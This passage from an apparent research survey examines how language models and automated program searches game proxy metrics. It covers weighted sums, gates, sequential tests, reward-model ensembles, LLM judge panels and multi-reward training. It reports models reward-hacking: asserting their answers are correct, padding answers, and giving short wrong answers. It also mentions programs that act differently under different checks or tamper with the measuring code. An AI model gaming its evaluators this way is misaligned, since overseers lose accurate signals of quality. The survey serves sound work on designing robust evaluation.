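Braganza measures the quality of a proxy by the angle between the direction that raises the proxy fastest and the direction that serves the goal. The cosine of this angle shows how much the goal gains from work aimed only at the proxy. It is 1 for a perfect proxy, 0 for an unrelated one, and negative if pursuing the proxy harms the goal. In the 12-unit example with square roots, scoring one quality gives an angle of about 55 degrees and a cosine of 0.58, while scoring two gives 35 degrees and 0.82. The cosines match the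 fractions of the best possible value in the table, 3.46/6 and 4.90/6. Adding a metric therefore helps by reducing the angle between the combined score and the goal, but badly chosen weights can increase it again.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of one point on the first metric offsets a loss of 2.33 points on the second, wherever the program is on the scale. A very fast program can therefore trade the last of its correctness for more speed at the same rate as a slow program that gives up only a little.

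How the search responds also depends on how hard each metric is to raise. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and another point takes 2 units of effort on the first metric and 0.5 on the second. Each unit of effort then adds 0.35 to the total score through the first metric and 0.6 through the second, so effort on the second raises the total faster, despite its lower weight. This holds until another point on the second metric takes about 0.86 units of effort.

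An exploit raises a metric with unusually little effort, so weights that are sensible for honest programs can stop working once the search finds one. If faking a point on the second metric takes only 0.05 units of effort, each unit spent on faking adds 6 to the total score, about 17 times as much as a unit spent on the first metric. Lowering the second weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would still leave faking nearly six times as rewarding.

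Weights can cause serious damage even without exploits. In the example with 12 units of effort, if each of the three metrics reports the exact amount of effort instead of its square root, and the weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, an even split scores 4.00. Putting all 12 units into the first quality scores 4.08, so the search chooses that option. Its true value is 3.46, no better than if the scorer had measured only the first quality.

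With exactly equal weights, every split gets the same score, so the scorer doesn't favor a balanced one. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same sensitivity in their model, where a worker who can move effort freely between two tasks does both only if their rates of pay are equal. A designer can avoid this by giving each metric diminishing returns, as the square roots did. Multiplying the three metrics or taking their minimum would also lead the search to the even split in this example.

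### Gates stop the trade only up to their thresholds

With a gate, a candidate can't make up for falling below the minimum on one quality by doing better on another. Suppose the scorer requires a minimum amount of effort on the second and third qualities, then uses only the first quality to rank the candidates that pass. The best-scoring candidate meets each minimum exactly and puts all its remaining effort into the first quality.

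| Minimum for the second and third qualities | Effort on each | True value (square roots) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 10, 1, 1 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 8, 2, 2 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 3 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 2, 5, 5 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 0, 6, 6 | 4.90 |

Even a low gate recovers most of the loss, and any minimum from 2 to 5 leaves the result within 6% of the best. The weighted sum was much more sensitive, since a difference of 0.01 between weights was enough to ruin the result. Gates also help when neglect does great harm. With logarithms, a minimum of 1 unit limits the loss to 1.86, whereas the loss had no limit without the gate.

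However, a gate gives no incentive to improve a program beyond the threshold. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) repeats a warning that people will treat a limit as a target. Regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, and once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible. Some crews may now be more overworked than before the measurement began. Designers should therefore set a threshold that would be acceptable for every winning program, because winners will tend to score right at the threshold.

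### Passing tests one at a time

Gates also rely on a candidate meeting every condition at once. A candidate that can change between tests may pass each one without ever meeting all the conditions at the same time. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, using the example of a job applicant who, after passing one round of interviews, can prepare only for the next.

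In this model, each applicant is a point whose coordinates are measurable features. Each test is a straight boundary, and applicants on one side of it pass. Applicants know all the tests in advance and can move, with effort equal to the distance they travel. Moving changes how they appear to the tests but not how qualified they are. An applicant is qualified only if their original position would have passed every test.

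In one of the paper's examples, an applicant starts at (0, 0). The first test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ to be at least 1, and the second requires x₁ to be at least 1. The nearest point that passes both is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. But the applicant can move to (0, 0.25) to pass the first test and then to (1, 0.25) to pass the second, a total distance of 1.25. The final position fails the first test, but the applicant doesn't have to take that test again.

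That saving is modest, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the first test requires x₁/30 + x₂ to be at least 1, and the second requires x₁/30 − x₂ to be at least 1. Passing both at once requires x₁ to be at least 30, so an applicant who starts at (0, 0) must move 30 units. An applicant who takes the tests in turn can move to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), a total of 3 units, without changing x₁. If 30 is replaced with 300, passing both tests at once requires moving 100 times as far as passing them in turn.

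The general rule for two tests and two features covers applicants who fail the first test and would still fail the second after moving the shortest distance needed to pass the first. The points that pass both tests form a wedge, whose corner is where the two boundaries cross. Let θ be the angle of the wedge at that corner, d the applicant's distance from the first boundary, and p the distance along that boundary from the corner to the point nearest the applicant.

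If the wedge is narrow, the cheapest route is a zig-zag. The applicant first moves to the first boundary, along a line tilted towards the corner by θ from the shortest route. They then take the shortest route to the second boundary. The total cost is

d cos θ + p sin θ,

compared with √(d² + p²) for going straight to the corner. In the example that starts at (0, 0), d is 0.2, p is 1.4 and θ is about 53 degrees, so the cheapest zig-zag costs 1.24. If the wedge narrowed to 10 degrees while d and p stayed the same, the zig-zag would cost only 0.44, and the direct route would still cost 1.41.

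The zig-zag stops helping when tan θ exceeds p/d, which happens at about 82 degrees for this applicant. At 90 degrees or more, it helps no one. When the wedge is narrow, the tests reward nearly opposite changes, so what helps an applicant pass one tends to hurt them on the other. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because conflicting tests are hard to pass together but can be easy to pass separately.

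Zig-zags also offer no advantage when every test is *monotone*, meaning that raising any feature never turns a pass into a fail. An applicant's gains for one test then still count in the next. Cohen and colleagues note that real tests can break this condition. For example, a larger credit card balance can raise a credit score up to a point and then lower it.

Most program searches run all their metrics on the same version of a program, which prevents this kind of zig-zag. The danger arises if a pipeline checks correctness early, keeps editing the program for speed, and never repeats the correctness check. A program that behaves differently under different checks can get the same advantage without any edits. The obvious precaution is to rerun every check on the final, unchanged program, under conditions that do not reveal which check is running.

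Cohen and colleagues also propose raising every threshold by the greatest distance an applicant can move, so that nobody who originally failed a test can move far enough to pass it. Among the rules that admit no unqualified applicants, this one admits the most qualified applicants. It admits more of them when the tests come one at a time, because qualified applicants can zig-zag to the raised thresholds too. But this defence requires knowing how far applicants can move, and there may be no useful limit on how far a search that makes thousands of edits can move.

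These results treat all movement as gaming, but a search can also improve a program. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) models both gaming and improvement in a series of tests that become harder and more rewarding. It compares people who never game the tests with people who never truly improve, and looks for sequences of tests that leave the honest group better off in the long run. Successive tests can encourage real improvement if their designer chooses the levels well.

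### The case for diverse metrics

Manheim recommends using several different measures, and his argument applies mainly to the problem of unmeasured qualities. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing, and the school has an incentive to cut them. Adding even a crude measure, such as the hours spent on art, reduces that incentive.

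The 12-unit example supports him. Suppose the scorer uses square roots and gives the second and third qualities only a quarter of the first one's weight. The true value is 4.90, the same as when the scorer gives two qualities full weight and ignores the third. Raising the two lower weights to half the first one's increases the true value to 5.66. An imprecise weight on a neglected quality is much better than none, provided the metrics have diminishing returns.

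Manheim also offers partial answers to the problem of weights. Measures that require different behaviour can make a combined score harder to game, because improving one tends to hurt another. He acknowledges that a complicated score also makes it harder for its designers to work out how people might game it. He suggests choosing the weights at random too, so that nobody knows in advance which measure will be most worth improving.

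Random weights may help less in a program search than they do with people. An employee has to commit to one way of working before learning the weights, but a search can submit thousands of candidates. If each metric simply measures the effort spent on it, a program that specialises in the metric with the largest weight will score at least as well as a balanced program, whatever weights are drawn, so the search only needs one specialist for each metric.

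The argument for diversity does not cover candidates that change between tests. Manheim warns that adding metrics may be unwise if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing students in more subjects does not reduce cheating on tests, and it takes more time away from lessons. The evaluator also has to find out how people could game each new measure.

Some measures may be more useful if they are left out of the score. Braganza argues that a measure stays informative as long as it plays only a minor part in the competition, because competitors have little reason to distort it. A team could record memory use or held-out accuracy throughout a search without selecting on either, and inspect the leading programs if either suddenly fell.

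## Experiments with several learned judges

If extra metrics help only when their errors differ, the most direct test is to optimise a language model against several judges that score the same quality, then measure that quality separately. This test involves no trade-offs between qualities, so any gaming that remains comes from the judges' own errors. Researchers have run it since 2023, mostly with reward models and more recently with language models that grade answers.

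### A large model in place of people

The early experiments grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Checking whether high scores reflect better answers would require new human ratings throughout training, which are expensive.

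*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the training data, smaller "proxy" reward models learn from the labels, and a language model trains against the proxies. The gold model then scores the language model's outputs. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the language model is gaming the proxy, which this literature calls overoptimisation. The setup treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it can't detect gaming that also raises the gold score.

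### Averages, worst cases and penalties for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this setup to test ensembles, or groups, of proxies. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally contained five proxies trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. The proxies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

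They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

- *Mean optimisation* uses the average.
- *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* uses the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose all five judges give an honest answer 5.5 points. An exploit that fools only one judge gets scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. Its average is 6, so it beats the honest answer under the first rule, but its lowest score is 5, so it loses under the second. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 6 − 2 = 4, and it also loses under the third rule. But an exploit that gets 10 points from every judge scores 10 under all three rules.

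In the first set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked one. For 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test, because the language model could adapt to the judges over 3,000 training steps. The two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single judge, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

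Disagreement among the proxies helps explain why the conservative rules worked. When the language model trained on the average score with noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies rose about 2.5 times, but with the uncertainty penalty it rose by only about 20%. Averaging therefore let the model move towards answers that only some proxies overrated. Ensembles of four usually did about as well as ensembles of five, which fits the limit on effective judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

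### Judges with different pretraining

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may inherit the same errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences instead of a gold model.

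The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences appeared when they were used to select summaries. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 points above. Models that shared a pretraining seed therefore missed about half of the exaggeration that the others detected.

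Ensembles of five judges showed the same difference. A larger reward model compared the summaries the judges chose with those of the original language model. The choices of a single 3-billion-parameter judge won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five judges with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for five with different pretraining seeds. On a dialogue task with 32 answers to choose from, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Averaging the judges' scores was usually the best method or close to it. Taking the lowest score generally did worse, unlike in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

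Different pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning with weak judges. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for the dialogue task when the judges had 220 million parameters. A lower penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| Judges (scores averaged) | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
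| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The three options barely differed when the penalty was high. At the lowest penalty, only the judges with different pretraining preserved most of the gain, and even their result fell from 1.75 to 1.22. Better judges helped at least as much as more judges. A single judge with 770 million parameters reached 1.83 at its best setting, slightly above the best result for five of the smaller judges, even though those five have more parameters in total.

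Some exploits fooled every member of an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by comparing the trained models' output with the answers that people had rated:

- On the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text.
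- On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little here, probably because all the judges rewarded the same simple strategy.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes a model towards unusual answers, where all the judges extrapolate in the same wrong way. A penalty for disagreement then has little effect, because the judges mostly agree.

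The setup with a gold model probably made ensembles look better than they are. There, the proxies' errors come from limited data, limited size and random label noise, and much of that error varies between training runs. Human preference data can also contain patterns that bias every judge in the same direction. The large reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues used for evaluation may have missed some of these errors because it was trained on the same preference data as the judges. A separate language model, PaLM 2, detected more gaming in the same experiments.

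Later work supports averaging but gives less support to the worst-case rule. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared three kinds of ensemble, each with four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, with its own method, which merges several specialised parts into one reward model. Among language models trained with the ensembles, those trained with a plain average did best against those trained with the merged model. One of the merged model's two versions lost to the plain average, winning 11.8% of comparisons and losing 17.1%, but beat the worst-case rule, winning 27.0% and losing 9.6%. The other version beat all three kinds of ensemble and scored answers in about a quarter of the time. Its gold score still declined after reaching a peak, so some overoptimisation remained.

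### Four evaluators and a late collapse

A language model can also grade answers without being trained as a reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes" as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. When the model graded its own answers, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers.

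When the researchers continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that repeated its answer and included emphatic claims that the answer was correct. Some solutions gave the answer before any calculation.

The researchers then tried four evaluators: the model itself, which kept changing as it trained, and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but after an initial improvement, the same collapse occurred late in training. The model had again learned reasoning patterns that most evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

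Averaging the logarithms already penalises exploits that fail to convince one evaluator. Suppose three evaluators give a "yes" probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01. The ordinary average is about 0.75, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a combined probability of only 0.31. The collapse therefore suggests that the evaluators shared important errors. However, the panel was not especially strong, as SmolLM3 had also led to declining accuracy when used alone.

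Giving one evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding three more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's "yes" probability, which may help explain why so few answers were enough. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 0.1, but if the evaluator sees the correct answer and lowers the probability to 0.001, the reward is −6.9, so an occasional check can outweigh many small gains from persuasive writing.

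### Panels that must agree

A stricter panel accepts an answer only if every judge does. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested such a panel on GSM8K answers from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote answers, judged them itself without seeing the correct answers, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

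Zhou then showed the answers to judges from two other model families. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in the first of three training runs. The last row is the product of the three individual rates, which is the share the panel would accept if the judges' errors were independent.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
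| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three agree | 44% | 55% |
| Expected with independent errors | 24% | 47% |

Before training, the judges' shared errors nearly doubled the rate at which the panel accepted wrong answers. After training, the main problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers on its own. Even if the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed almost half of the wrong answers. It actually passed 65%, averaged over the three runs. Training had targeted only the Qwen judge, so the other judges' errors show that exploits can transfer between model families. Zhou also reports that training directly against the panel did not solve the problem.

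Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by limiting the model's written reasoning, because the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When models of this kind could reason normally, they were 76% to 88% accurate and the gap fell from about 74 percentage points to between 9 and 13. A panel is therefore most at risk on difficult tasks where most candidates fail, and many candidates in a program search do fail.

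Judges can also share errors that lead them to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges strict enough to encourage caution tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers of this kind. On questions outside the training data, the trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. With a single strict judge, the rates were 82% and 98%, so the vote gave little protection.

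In a program search, several reviewers that penalize the same unusual technique could similarly steer the search away from correct programs that use it. The errors that spread in these experiments involved whole categories of questions or the form of an answer, such as its length. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the trained model mostly repeated the mistake only on that question.

### Adding a different kind of check

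If judges share errors because they all look for plausible answers, changing how one of them works may help more than adding another. Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. Telling the judge to recompute the answer while looking at the candidate's did not help. The method suits problems with short answers that the judge can usually solve, which excludes many searches for new programs.

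*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes training with both a learned reward model and a rule-based check of correctness. On problems whose answers are hard to verify, this reached an accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 54.0% and 54.5% for training with two learned verifiers. The gain is small, and the comparison does not show how much the reward model added to the rule-based check. Simply mixing the two rewards often made training unstable, so the benefit depends on how they are combined.

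Rentschler and Roberts trained one model on eight reading datasets using only a rule that checked answers against references, and another using the rule plus a judge that checked whether answers came from the supplied text. Adding the judge reduced average accuracy on those datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because of a large drop on one of them. But accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test where the supplied text contradicts common knowledge. Because the judge measured a second quality, these results partly reflect a trade-off between qualities, not just better detection of wrong answers.

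### From learned judges to program scorers

Choosing the best of many answers is similar to a single round of program search. Reinforcement learning is closer to a long search, since later answers build on what scored well before. Ensembles failed more often with reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, though, a program search usually leaves the language model unchanged, so it may find different exploits or take longer to find them.

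The experiments apply most directly to scorers that use several language models to review the same code. These reviewers can be weak even when the model writing the code has not been trained to fool them. Zhou had a small model write solutions to programming problems and then judge them without running the code. The model accepted about 45% of the solutions that failed a separate set of tests. Running such tests would probably add more protection than adding another reviewer that only reads the code.

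Learned judges tend to share errors because they learned from similar data. A scorer that combines tests, a timer and a memory meter differs because its metrics have no training data in common. The experiments leave out programs that tamper with the measuring code or gain speed by skipping part of the work.

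## Experiments with weighted sums of different qualities

When several judges score the same quality, the main danger is that they share errors. Metrics for different qualities can also pull a model in different directions, as when one reward favours correct answers and another favours short ones. Researchers have trained language models on such mixtures for several years, usually by adding the rewards together. A common sign of trouble is a total score that rises while the most important quality stalls or falls. There are three possible causes:

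- *Badly chosen weights.* Each metric is accurate, but the sum pays too much for one of them. For example, a model gives up correct answers for short ones, and its answers really are shorter.
- *Information lost in training.* The sum ranks answers as its designers intended, but the training algorithm blurs the differences between them. A different algorithm does better with the same rewards.
- *An exploit.* A score rises without the quality it stands for, as when a model earns a reward for detail by repeating itself.

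Only an exploit is gaming, although some papers also use "reward hacking" for badly chosen weights.

### An early test with two rewards

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first study of overoptimisation with a combined reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which scores how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the model's line had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information.

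Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of six other text metrics as a stand-in for true quality. Three measured overlap with the person's wording and three measured variety. They chose this average because it rose and then fell as training pushed either reward higher. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often combined rewards fail, but it can compare ways of responding when they do.

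To find where each of the two rewards stopped tracking quality, the researchers trained models on one reward at a time and plotted quality against the reward. The peak of each curve marked the highest useful score. They then fitted a surface to the same data to show how quality depended on both rewards together. This surface peaked at a different pair of scores than the separate curves did, and using that pair as targets in later training gave better results.

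Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards, since raising one also changes the other. But they studied only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation, so the experiment cannot show how far a stronger correlation would move the peak.

Their best method trained the model to match the two target scores exactly while staying close to its original version. The weight on each reward rose when its score was below the target and fell when the score was above it, becoming negative if necessary. A similar method treated the targets as minimums. Both reached higher quality than a sum with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. The method with exact targets was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

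Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse. One version maximised the usual sum but capped each reward at its limit, and it did less well than the two best methods. Moskovitz and colleagues blame unstable weights for this.

All these methods need occasional measurements of true quality, which a team could instead use to decide when to stop. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that such limits keep a model near its starting point, so it may miss better answers that the reward model can still judge accurately. In their experiments, a reward model agreed with a stronger one on 76% of comparisons when the answers resembled its training data, but on only 58% when they did not. A high score is therefore more worrying when the answer is unlike those the reward model was trained on.

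### Adding terms to block exploits

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) provides a clearer case of true exploits. Kim and Seo tried to build a reward from simple terms that would steadily raise the score given by a large "gold" reward model. The first term was the number of words in the answer. The second was variety, the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number. The third was relevance to the question, as measured by a retrieval model. They multiplied the terms together and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result for up to 5,000 steps.

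The table shows the results of training on each reward. The last column is the rank correlation between the training reward and the gold score during training, which would be 1 if the two always rose together.

| Reward | Average length (tokens) | Repetition | On-topic sentences | Correlation with gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% | – |
| Length | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% | −0.66 |
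| Length × variety | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% | 0.05 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% | 0.86 |
| The same, with a separate rule for closed questions | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% | 0.99 |

With length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the answers kept getting longer and more repetitive. The variety term reduced the repetition, but the model could still pad its answers with new, off-topic material. Adding relevance largely stopped this padding. But with relevance alone, the gold score fell during training much as it did with length alone.

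Even the three terms together encouraged long, varied answers to questions that have one short answer, such as how many films are in a series. For these questions, Kim and Seo replaced length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer. The change mattered most on a separate test of following instructions, for models trained on a second dataset. The score was 34.9 before training and fell to 7.4 with length alone, 13.1 with variety added, and 22.6 with relevance added as well. With the change, it was 34.9 again.

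These results support using several metrics, since each new term reduced a failure that the earlier ones had allowed. But Kim and Seo chose the terms after seeing what went wrong without them. A team that adds metrics without looking at the winning answers may not know which ones it needs.

The large reward model was also an imperfect guide to quality. Training directly on its score cut the instruction-following result from 34.9 to 17.3. GPT-4 was misleading as a judge too. In its comparisons against a fixed baseline, the models trained without the rule for closed questions won 42% of the time, while the model trained with the rule won 37%.

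Kim and Seo also compared multiplying the terms with adding them. Adding them made answers longer and more repetitive and lowered the instruction-following score from 34.9 to 31.4. The sum's answers won 36.2% of comparisons, against 37.2% for the product's, so adding the terms did some harm but did not eliminate the benefit of including them.

### When one reward is easier to earn

The training experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly pair a difficult goal, such as solving a problem, with an easy one, such as keeping the answer short. In *GDPO*, an NVIDIA study, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics. A model earned one point for a correct answer and one point for staying within 4,000 tokens.

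In the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. The table shows the final results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. GRPO is the usual training algorithm, and GDPO is the alternative the researchers propose. Under the conditional reward, a short answer earned the length point only if it was correct.

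| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Plain sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional length reward, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditional length reward, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training with GRPO on the plain sum nearly eliminated long answers but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on the hardest test, where long reasoning probably matters most. The same training slightly raised accuracy on four other sets of mathematics problems.

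With GRPO, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

Such weights are hard to choose. Suppose a model can reason at length, which gives a correct answer 30% of the time, or reply briefly, which never does. With a weight of 1 on both correctness and brevity, reasoning scores 0.3 on average and a brief reply scores 1. Reasoning scores higher only if the weight on brevity is below 0.3. On a harder problem, where reasoning works 5% of the time, the weight has to be below 0.05. A weight that low would give the model little reason to be brief on easy problems.

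Whether a short wrong answer counts as an exploit depends on what the length reward was meant to encourage. If the designers wanted short answers, the length reward worked as intended and the problem is the weights. If they wanted efficient reasoning, a wrong answer that skips the reasoning is an exploit, like a program that runs fast because it leaves out part of its work.

Training on an easy reward does not always hurt performance on a harder one. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model on GSM8K problems using the sum of a format reward and a correctness reward. The share of answers in the right format rose from 42% to 98%, and the share that were both correct and in the right format rose from 30% to 65%.

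Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a model to write code. They combined a reward for passing tests and a conditional length reward with a third reward for code that ran without errors, even if its output was wrong. With GDPO, adding the third reward reduced the share of programs with errors by 4 to 11 percentage points across four benchmarks, but the share of tests passed also fell, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four benchmarks. A program that does nothing would earn the new reward, but these small changes don't suggest that the model relied on that trick.

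### What the training algorithm loses

Part of the accuracy loss on AIME came from the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and adds up the rewards for each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training favours each answer.

Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO converts them to −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same result, so GRPO reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more than one that earns a single reward. GDPO converts each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2.

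Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a weight. If every answer in a group is wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and the converted scores are the same whether length has a weight of 1 or 0.25. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before this step discards information about the trade-offs between them. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that a reward that varies a lot between answers can dominate the sum even when other rewards have substantial weights.

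Changing the algorithm while keeping the rewards fixed can reveal this failure. In the AIME table, moving from GRPO to GDPO with the plain sum recovered 2.9 of the 5.2 points lost and reduced the number of overlong answers. AIME is a small test, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Because both qualities improved with the same rewards, a trade-off between them cannot explain the difference.

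A program search that only ranks candidates by total score doesn't use this calculation, so it avoids this failure, but choosing the weights is still a problem.

### Paying for the easy quality only after the hard one

A conditional reward is a kind of gate, so the brief wrong reply in the example now earns nothing, however difficult the problem is. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model of GRPO. If the easier reward can be earned more reliably, a plain sum eventually drives training towards behaviour that favours that reward, whatever the starting point. A gate reverses this for any positive weight, as long as success on the main task remains possible.

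The same paper tested the idea on Qwen3-4B with an added reward for brevity. Under the plain sum, the model solved 22% of problems within four attempts. With the gate, it solved 58%, and its answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The effect is much larger than Liu and colleagues found, so the harm from a plain sum seems to vary a lot between setups.

Gates have worked for other easy rewards too. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes an agent that searches for medical information. When the developers added the scores for correctness and format together, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving, even though format made up only a small part of the total. After they rewarded format only when the answer was correct, both scores rose. *OpenReward* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that looks up evidence before judging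 answers. The model searched too much when the reward for using search tools had no gate and too little when there was no such reward, so the extra reward was useful once it was gated.

The strictness of the gate may matter. *H²R* (2026) trained a mathematics model with one reward for correct answers and another for good intermediate steps. Accuracy was 45.7% when wrong answers earned nothing, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate. The share of wrong answers with high scores for their steps was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2% respectively. All three accuracy figures are multiples of 1/46, so the test may have had only 46 problems. The strictest gate would then have led the other two by only two and three problems.

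Some tasks have no clean line between right and wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a formula for a search agent whose answers can be partly right:

R = F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (the sum of the other rewards).

F₁ measures how well the answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over that range. The other rewards cover the use of evidence, the amount of searching, redundancy and unnecessary actions. A completely wrong answer earns nothing from them, a half-right answer earns 31% of their value and a fully correct one earns 73%. The formula also removes the penalties for waste when an answer is completely wrong, so the agent gains nothing by putting less effort into a failed attempt.

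When the two goals conflict, a gate can improve one while making the other worse. In the AIME experiment with GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A gate also needs a reliable test of the main quality. The mathematics experiments had reference answers, which made false passes rare, but incorrect programs can sometimes pass their tests.

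### Rubrics with many criteria

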